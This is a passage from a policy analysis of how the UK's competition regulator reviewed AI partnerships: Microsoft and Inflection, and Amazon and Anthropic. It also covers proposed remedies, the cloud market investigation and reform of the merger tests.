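UK law distinguishes a business from "bare assets". The Supreme Court has held that the test is whether the buyer gets more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market. The CMA found that Microsoft did, because Inflection's team brought shared know-how and established projects, and carried on developing consumer AI at Microsoft, now for its chatbot, Copilot. The CMA reasoned that models soon become obsolete without people who can improve them, so the team is the core of any business in this field. It considered the team and its know-how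 sufficient on their own, with the licence as further support.

The CMA had not applied its merger rules to a hire of this kind before, and the law firm Weil called the result a significant expansion in the CMA's use of its powers. This was the coalition's clearest success on the law, whether or not its submission influenced the result. A company can no longer assume that it will avoid merger review by hiring a start-up's team instead of buying the start-up.

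#### How ChatGPT gave the CMA jurisdiction

The deal still had to meet one of the size tests. Inflection's UK sales were below the turnover threshold, which left the share of supply test. The CMA used estimates from SimilarWeb, a traffic-analysis firm, of UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024, the month before the deal, and published the results only as ranges. Copilot and Pi each had between 0 and 5% of visits, so together they had no more than about 10%, far below the 25% the test requires.

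ChatGPT had 60–70% of visits, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of its material influence over OpenAI. Pi's visits supplied the necessary increase, and the combined share was also 60–70%. Without ChatGPT the Inflection deal would have failed the test on this measure, so the OpenAI partnership gave the CMA the power to review a much smaller deal.

Microsoft objected that Pi had stayed with Inflection, so the staff had brought no market share with them. The CMA replied that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best measure of the business that had moved. Microsoft also complained that the data left out people who used chatbots through apps. The CMA accepted this but thought the data good enough for a test of jurisdiction.

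#### Why the loss of Inflection did not matter

The CMA assessed the deal against the competition that existed just before it, because it had received no evidence to support a different comparison. It then looked for harm in two markets, consumer chatbots and foundation models, and found that Inflection was a weak competitor in both.

Pi was tenth of the 14 chatbots and substantially smaller than the ninth. Its share of visits stayed broadly flat between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew. Inflection's model did about as well as many others on standard benchmarks. The company promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as its special strength, but several competitors said other chatbots had similar abilities, and one called emotional intelligence a "marginal differentiator, at best". Most competitors knew little about Inflection. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned it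 and contained no sign that Microsoft was responding to its plans. Inflection had only begun to approach businesses about its foundation models, and none of the potential customers that the CMA asked could name a feature that made it more attractive than established suppliers.

An acquisition can be a killer acquisition if the target might have become a strong rival, even if it was not one yet. The CMA considered whether this was true of Inflection. It acknowledged that Inflection had talented engineers and leaders, and it found references to Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence in an unnamed company's documents from late 2022 to mid-2023. But it also found "compelling evidence" that Inflection would have struggled to carry out its plans. It withheld much of that evidence from the published decision, so outsiders cannot check the finding that counted most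 against the coalition's claim.

The coalition's prediction about the internal documents is also hard to test. Inflection had started planning a service for businesses before the deal, which suggests that Microsoft was not the only cause of the change. The CMA found the companies' stated reasons broadly consistent with the evidence but added that some Microsoft documents pointed to further motives, which it also withheld.

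The CMA examined only how much competition was lost when Inflection stopped being a rival, not what Microsoft gained. It did not answer the coalition's argument that Inflection's staff would help Microsoft entrench itself in office software, operating systems and cloud services. It should have, because by the coalition's figures Microsoft paid about $650 million in a deal with a company that hardly mattered as a competitor. The most likely explanation is that the team was worth much more with Microsoft's money, computing power and customers than it was with Pi.

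The coalition doubted that anyone would hear from Inflection again, but the company continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and made its model available to other businesses, including through Azure. Consumers were no longer its priority. On 26 August 2024, nine days before the CMA cleared the deal, Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power while it built up its business service. It also said it would let users export their data, making it easier to switch to another chatbot.

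### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was by far the largest of the three deals. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through notes convertible into non-voting shares, and became Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider. Anthropic was to use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips for future models and to offer those models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for accessing AI models.

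The coalition thought these terms gave Amazon material influence. It pointed to Anthropic's reliance on Amazon for "mission critical workloads", an apparent requirement to use Amazon's chips, early access to some features for Amazon's cloud customers, and the $4 billion investment. It argued that the cloud arrangement could be exclusive in practice if Anthropic had no real incentive to use other providers, and that the chip terms made it harder for other chipmakers to win Anthropic's business. It also expected the investment to discourage Anthropic from competing directly with Amazon.

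The CMA did not decide whether any of this was right. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), published after the CMA's decision of 27 September, explains that Anthropic's UK sales were below the turnover threshold. The CMA had also tried various descriptions of what both companies supplied and various ways of measuring their shares, but none met the share of supply test. Figures from the Inflection case may explain why: Claude had only 5–10% of UK chatbot visits in April 2024, and Amazon had no chatbot among the 14.

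The evidence the CMA published on influence is mixed. The agreements on compute, distribution and licensing were all non-exclusive, and Google's cloud also offered Claude, which weakens the coalition's claim of exclusivity in practice. But Amazon had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, which it had disclosed to the CMA in April 2024. The coalition did not mention this right. The CMA wrote that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence, so the coalition may have had a stronger case than it realised.

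The result is odd compared with the Inflection decision. The CMA could not review a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, one of the leading model developers, because the size tests do not measure how important a young developer may become. Yet it could review Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, a minor chatbot company, because Microsoft's partner ran the leading chatbot.

CCIA, the trade association that opposed the review, had predicted the outcome. It told the CMA that no plausible description of supply would give the two companies a combined 25% share and also show an increase in that share. Its best argument was that Amazon might have more than 25% of public cloud services, but Anthropic sold none and so added nothing to Amazon's share. CCIA also noted that the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors in foundation models, but that count is weak evidence of how many could match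 Claude.

CCIA objected more broadly to using merger control for partnerships at all. It said reviews would discourage investment in start-ups, and that the CMA would have to bring the same case repeatedly to deal with more than 90 partnerships. It preferred investigations of whole markets or of particular conduct. It also warned that delay would reduce the funding immediately available to Anthropic, but Amazon had paid the full $4 billion before the CMA asked for comments. The coalition agreed that reviewing deals one by one was unlikely to be enough, but it thought the effects of waiting would be harder to reverse, whereas CCIA thought this of premature intervention.

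The CMA decided on 19 November 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, because Google had no voting rights or board seat and Anthropic got its compute, distribution and funding from several companies (*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). It did not decide whether Google and Anthropic, which had two of the leading models, met the share of supply test.

Three days later Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, which doubled the sum that the coalition had complained about.

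## The remedies proposed and later UK policy

The coalition did not expect merger cases to be enough. In the May submission, which Article 19 published, it asked the CMA to unwind any partnership that proved anti-competitive, for example by tying a leading developer to one company's cloud. It added that authorities would soon need remedies that shape the whole market:

- structural intervention, such as making a company run one part of its business separately from another
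- access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, so that the owner of an important input supplies rivals on the same terms as its own business
- forced licensing, so that other firms can use a dominant company's technology
- "full corporate quarantines", which keep a dominant company out of a market altogether

The coalition did not explain how the deals would be unwound, which would differ in each case. Amazon could sell its investment in Anthropic, though Anthropic would still need a compute supplier. Microsoft could give up its licence to Inflection's technology, but no authority could make the engineers it hired return to Inflection. The coalition asked only for Phase 1 investigations "as a start", but the CMA can order a company to undo a merger only after Phase 2.

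The CMA would have to use other powers to impose the wider remedies. The coalition pointed to market investigations and to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which was then about to become law. Under that Act, the CMA can give a powerful digital firm "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct or intervene more deeply in the market.

### The AT&T decree of 1956

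The coalition's main precedent was AT&T, which in 1956 had 598,000 staff and a monopoly over the US telephone network. AT&T also controlled the research and manufacture of telephone equipment through Bell Labs. Bell Labs had developed the transistor, but according to the coalition, AT&T was slow to manufacture it because it wanted to protect its other businesses.

The US Justice Department sued to break up AT&T and settled for a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. In return for staying intact, AT&T had to keep out of computing and let competitors use more than 7,000 of its US patents royalty-free.

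The coalition relied on Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer's *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) as evidence of the effect of making AT&T license its patents. The paper compared new patents in fields where AT&T had to license its inventions with those in technologically similar fields where it did not. Over the first five years, patenting rose by 25% in the licensed fields relative to the others, and it kept rising afterwards. Small and new companies outside telecommunications accounted for most of the increase.

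This is good evidence that opening the patents encouraged invention, since the comparison allows for a general rise in research. It is not evidence about quarantines, because the comparison measured the effect of licensing and not of the ban on computing. It also does not suggest that licensing weakened AT&T in telephones. The coalition could fairly answer that it was trying to stop companies with power in an old market from taking over a new one, and the decree seems to have helped in new markets.

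The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A patent describes an invention publicly, so a capable company needs only permission to use it. The leading developers keep their models' weights secret, and a rival that obtained them would still need compute to run them. Models also go out of date quickly without the staff who improve them, as the CMA found in the Inflection case. An authority would therefore have to force developers to license each new model, which would reduce the reward for training the next one.

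### BT and Openreach

Openreach runs the local network that connects most British homes and offices to telephone and broadband services. It belongs to BT, which sells those services to the public, so BT could have favoured itself over competitors that need the same network. In a settlement with Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, BT agreed to separate Openreach from its retail business while keeping ownership. Openreach must supply competitors on the same terms as the rest of BT, including for any new technology it adds to the network. Ofcom's Openreach Monitoring Unit checks that it does.

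A cloud company that builds its own models has much the same conflict of interest. Equal access would directly address the CMA's concern that such a company might withhold compute from rivals.

But equal terms are easier to define for broadband. One line is much like another, so Ofcom can compare the price and service BT receives with what everyone else gets. Compute contracts differ in chip type, quantity and delivery date. When new chips are scarce, someone has to decide who gets them first. A regulator would also have to decide whether a start-up with a small order deserves the same price as OpenAI. Building a new data centre is also easier than building a second national telephone network, as OpenAI's work with Oracle and SoftBank shows.

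A more serious drawback of quarantines is that they remove competitors. If the CMA had barred Microsoft in 2024 from developing AI, Microsoft could not have later competed with OpenAI. AT&T was kept out of a young industry, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft already develop models and fund much of other developers' work. A ban on those investments would have forced Anthropic to replace billions of dollars from Amazon. The coalition rejected the claim that strong action would harm AI, but its two precedents are much better arguments for open access than for exclusion.

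### Pressure for growth

The political climate turned against intervention soon after the CMA had decided the first three cases. In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. According to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*, the Chancellor said this was because Bokkerink did not share "the strategic direction that this government are taking". Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, became interim chair.

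The government then drafted a strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA considers but does not have to follow, and issued the final version in May 2025. In *Open Markets’ Submission on the UK Government’s Strategic Steer to the CMA*, OMI welcomed the draft and accepted growth as an aim. It argued that strong enforcement produces growth by letting start-ups compete with dominant firms. It wanted the government to acknowledge this, along with benefits that growth figures may miss, such as better working conditions, a more varied press and less corporate influence over politics.

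Some of OMI's advice was about how the CMA should work: it asked the CMA to balance speed with rigour, consult civil society groups, and avoid collaborating so closely with businesses that they capture the regulator. OMI also warned against leaving foreign authorities to deal with multinational companies, an approach roughly like the one ITIF had recommended in the OpenAI case.

The CMA responded to the steer with what it calls the 4Ps: pace, predictability, proportionality and process. It also reviewed the remedies it uses in merger cases. In Article 19's *CMA Consultation* (2025), a group of civil society organisations called for "strict and vigorous enforcement". The Open Markets Institute, which took part in a joint response, warned that pace and proportionality must not lead to unworkable remedies or replace thorough analysis. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, the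 CMA has since become more willing to accept companies' promises about their conduct, although it still prefers structural remedies.

### The cloud investigation

The coalition's wider remedies had their best chance in cloud services, where the CMA had begun a market investigation in October 2023. In its final decision, published on 31 July 2025, an independent inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Together they received up to 70% of UK customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*.

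The group identified several obstacles for customers. Cloud companies charged "egress fees" to move data out, and their services did not work well with those of competitors. Microsoft's licensing terms also made its software less attractive to run on other companies' clouds. A FRAND rule fits this last problem better than it fits AI partnerships, because Microsoft sells the same software to everyone and a regulator can compare the terms.

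AI was a minor part of the CMA's cloud findings. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reported that the CMA thought AI had a limited effect on cloud competition so far, but expected the effect to grow because cloud providers and model developers are so closely connected. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services, but did not order a break-up or a quarantine.

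On 31 March 2026, the board decided against this for now. Instead, the CMA announced that both companies would voluntarily reduce egress fees and make their services work better with others. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly to address the licensing problem. Gurr took no part in the decision.

In 2025 Macfarlanes thought a cloud investigation was likely within a year. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the firm called the decision a surprise and asked whether the CMA was using its new powers enough. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry group, defended the decision in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. He called it "sensible and pragmatic" and said voluntary changes reduce the risk of unintended consequences from a remedy. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company,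 replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

By October AWS and Microsoft had done some of what they promised. Both had connected their data centres directly to competitors', beginning with Google's, and had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*. The CMA also asked for easier management of logins across several clouds and for systems that customers can move without extra work, and on 19 November it began collecting evidence on both, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

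The voluntary approach has produced results, probably faster than a contested order would have. The threat of an investigation may explain much of that. But lower switching costs make little difference when a contract commits a developer to one cloud, and the coalition's complaint was about such contracts.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for a group of products that includes Windows, Office, server software and databases. Google and Apple already have this status in other markets. The CMA wants to look early on at Microsoft's licensing terms for rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products, including Copilot, are open to others. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

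A designation would bring the CMA closer to the coalition's idea of fair access than any of the merger cases did. It would also address one of the coalition's main fears, that Microsoft would use AI to strengthen its hold on office software. It would not affect Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and Amazon faces no comparable proposal.

### Reform of the merger tests

Parliament had already added a "hybrid" test relevant to these cases through the 2024 Act, with effect from January 2025. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* lists it alongside the turnover and share of supply tests. The CMA can use it if one company has at least 33% of the UK supply of some good or service and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has a connection to the UK, regardless of its sales. The two need not sell the same thing.

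This would probably have removed the obstacle in the Amazon and Anthropic case, because Amazon is likely to have a third of the UK supply of some cloud service and Anthropic had British customers. The CMA would still have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence, and then whether the deal harmed competition. In the Inflection case, the CMA might not have needed ChatGPT's market share to gain jurisdiction. The outcomes of the OpenAI and Mistral cases would not have changed, because both failed on control, not size.

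The government's next proposals would narrow the CMA's powers. In January 2026 the Department for Business and Trade opened a consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, aimed at making merger control more predictable. At present the CMA can measure share of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The government would delete the last option and give the CMA a closed list of factors for assessing material influence.

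A narrower law could not have let the CMA review deals that were already outside its powers. The CMA's jurisdiction over Inflection rested on visits to chatbot websites, and such a law might have removed it, though Microsoft would have kept the team either way. The CMA could have argued that visits are a measure of quantity, but Microsoft would presumably have disagreed.

The list of factors for material influence could matter more in future. Davis Polk expects the factors to remain broad enough to catch most deals, and gives "consultancy arrangements" as an example. But if the final list left out supply contracts, such as those for compute, the CMA could no longer apply the principle it accepted in the Mistral decision, that a developer's dependence on a cloud company can amount to influence.

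Business lawyers mostly support the change or want it to go further. Cleary Gottlieb argues that the CMA has stretched the tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK, which makes companies less confident that the system is fair. UK Private Capital, which represents investors, would prefer a test based on market share, as other countries have. The CMA itself supports "the vast majority" of the package. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* (2026) object to some of the proposals, arguing that they would give the CMA too much discretion and could discourage investment.

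OMI does not appear to have published a response to this consultation. Its ally the Balanced Economy Project did, and focused on who makes the CMA's decisions. The government wants committees of the CMA's board to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases, and ministers to have a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance. The Balanced Economy Project argues that this would build political pressure into the CMA's decisions when the UK needs stronger enforcement. That concern is reasonable, since ministers had removed the CMA's chair over strategy a year earlier, although none of the four deals reached a panel. The consumer group Which? (2026) saw possible improvements in the package but found little evidence for several proposals.

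The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech in May 2026. At the end of October, the department was still analysing the responses to its consultation.
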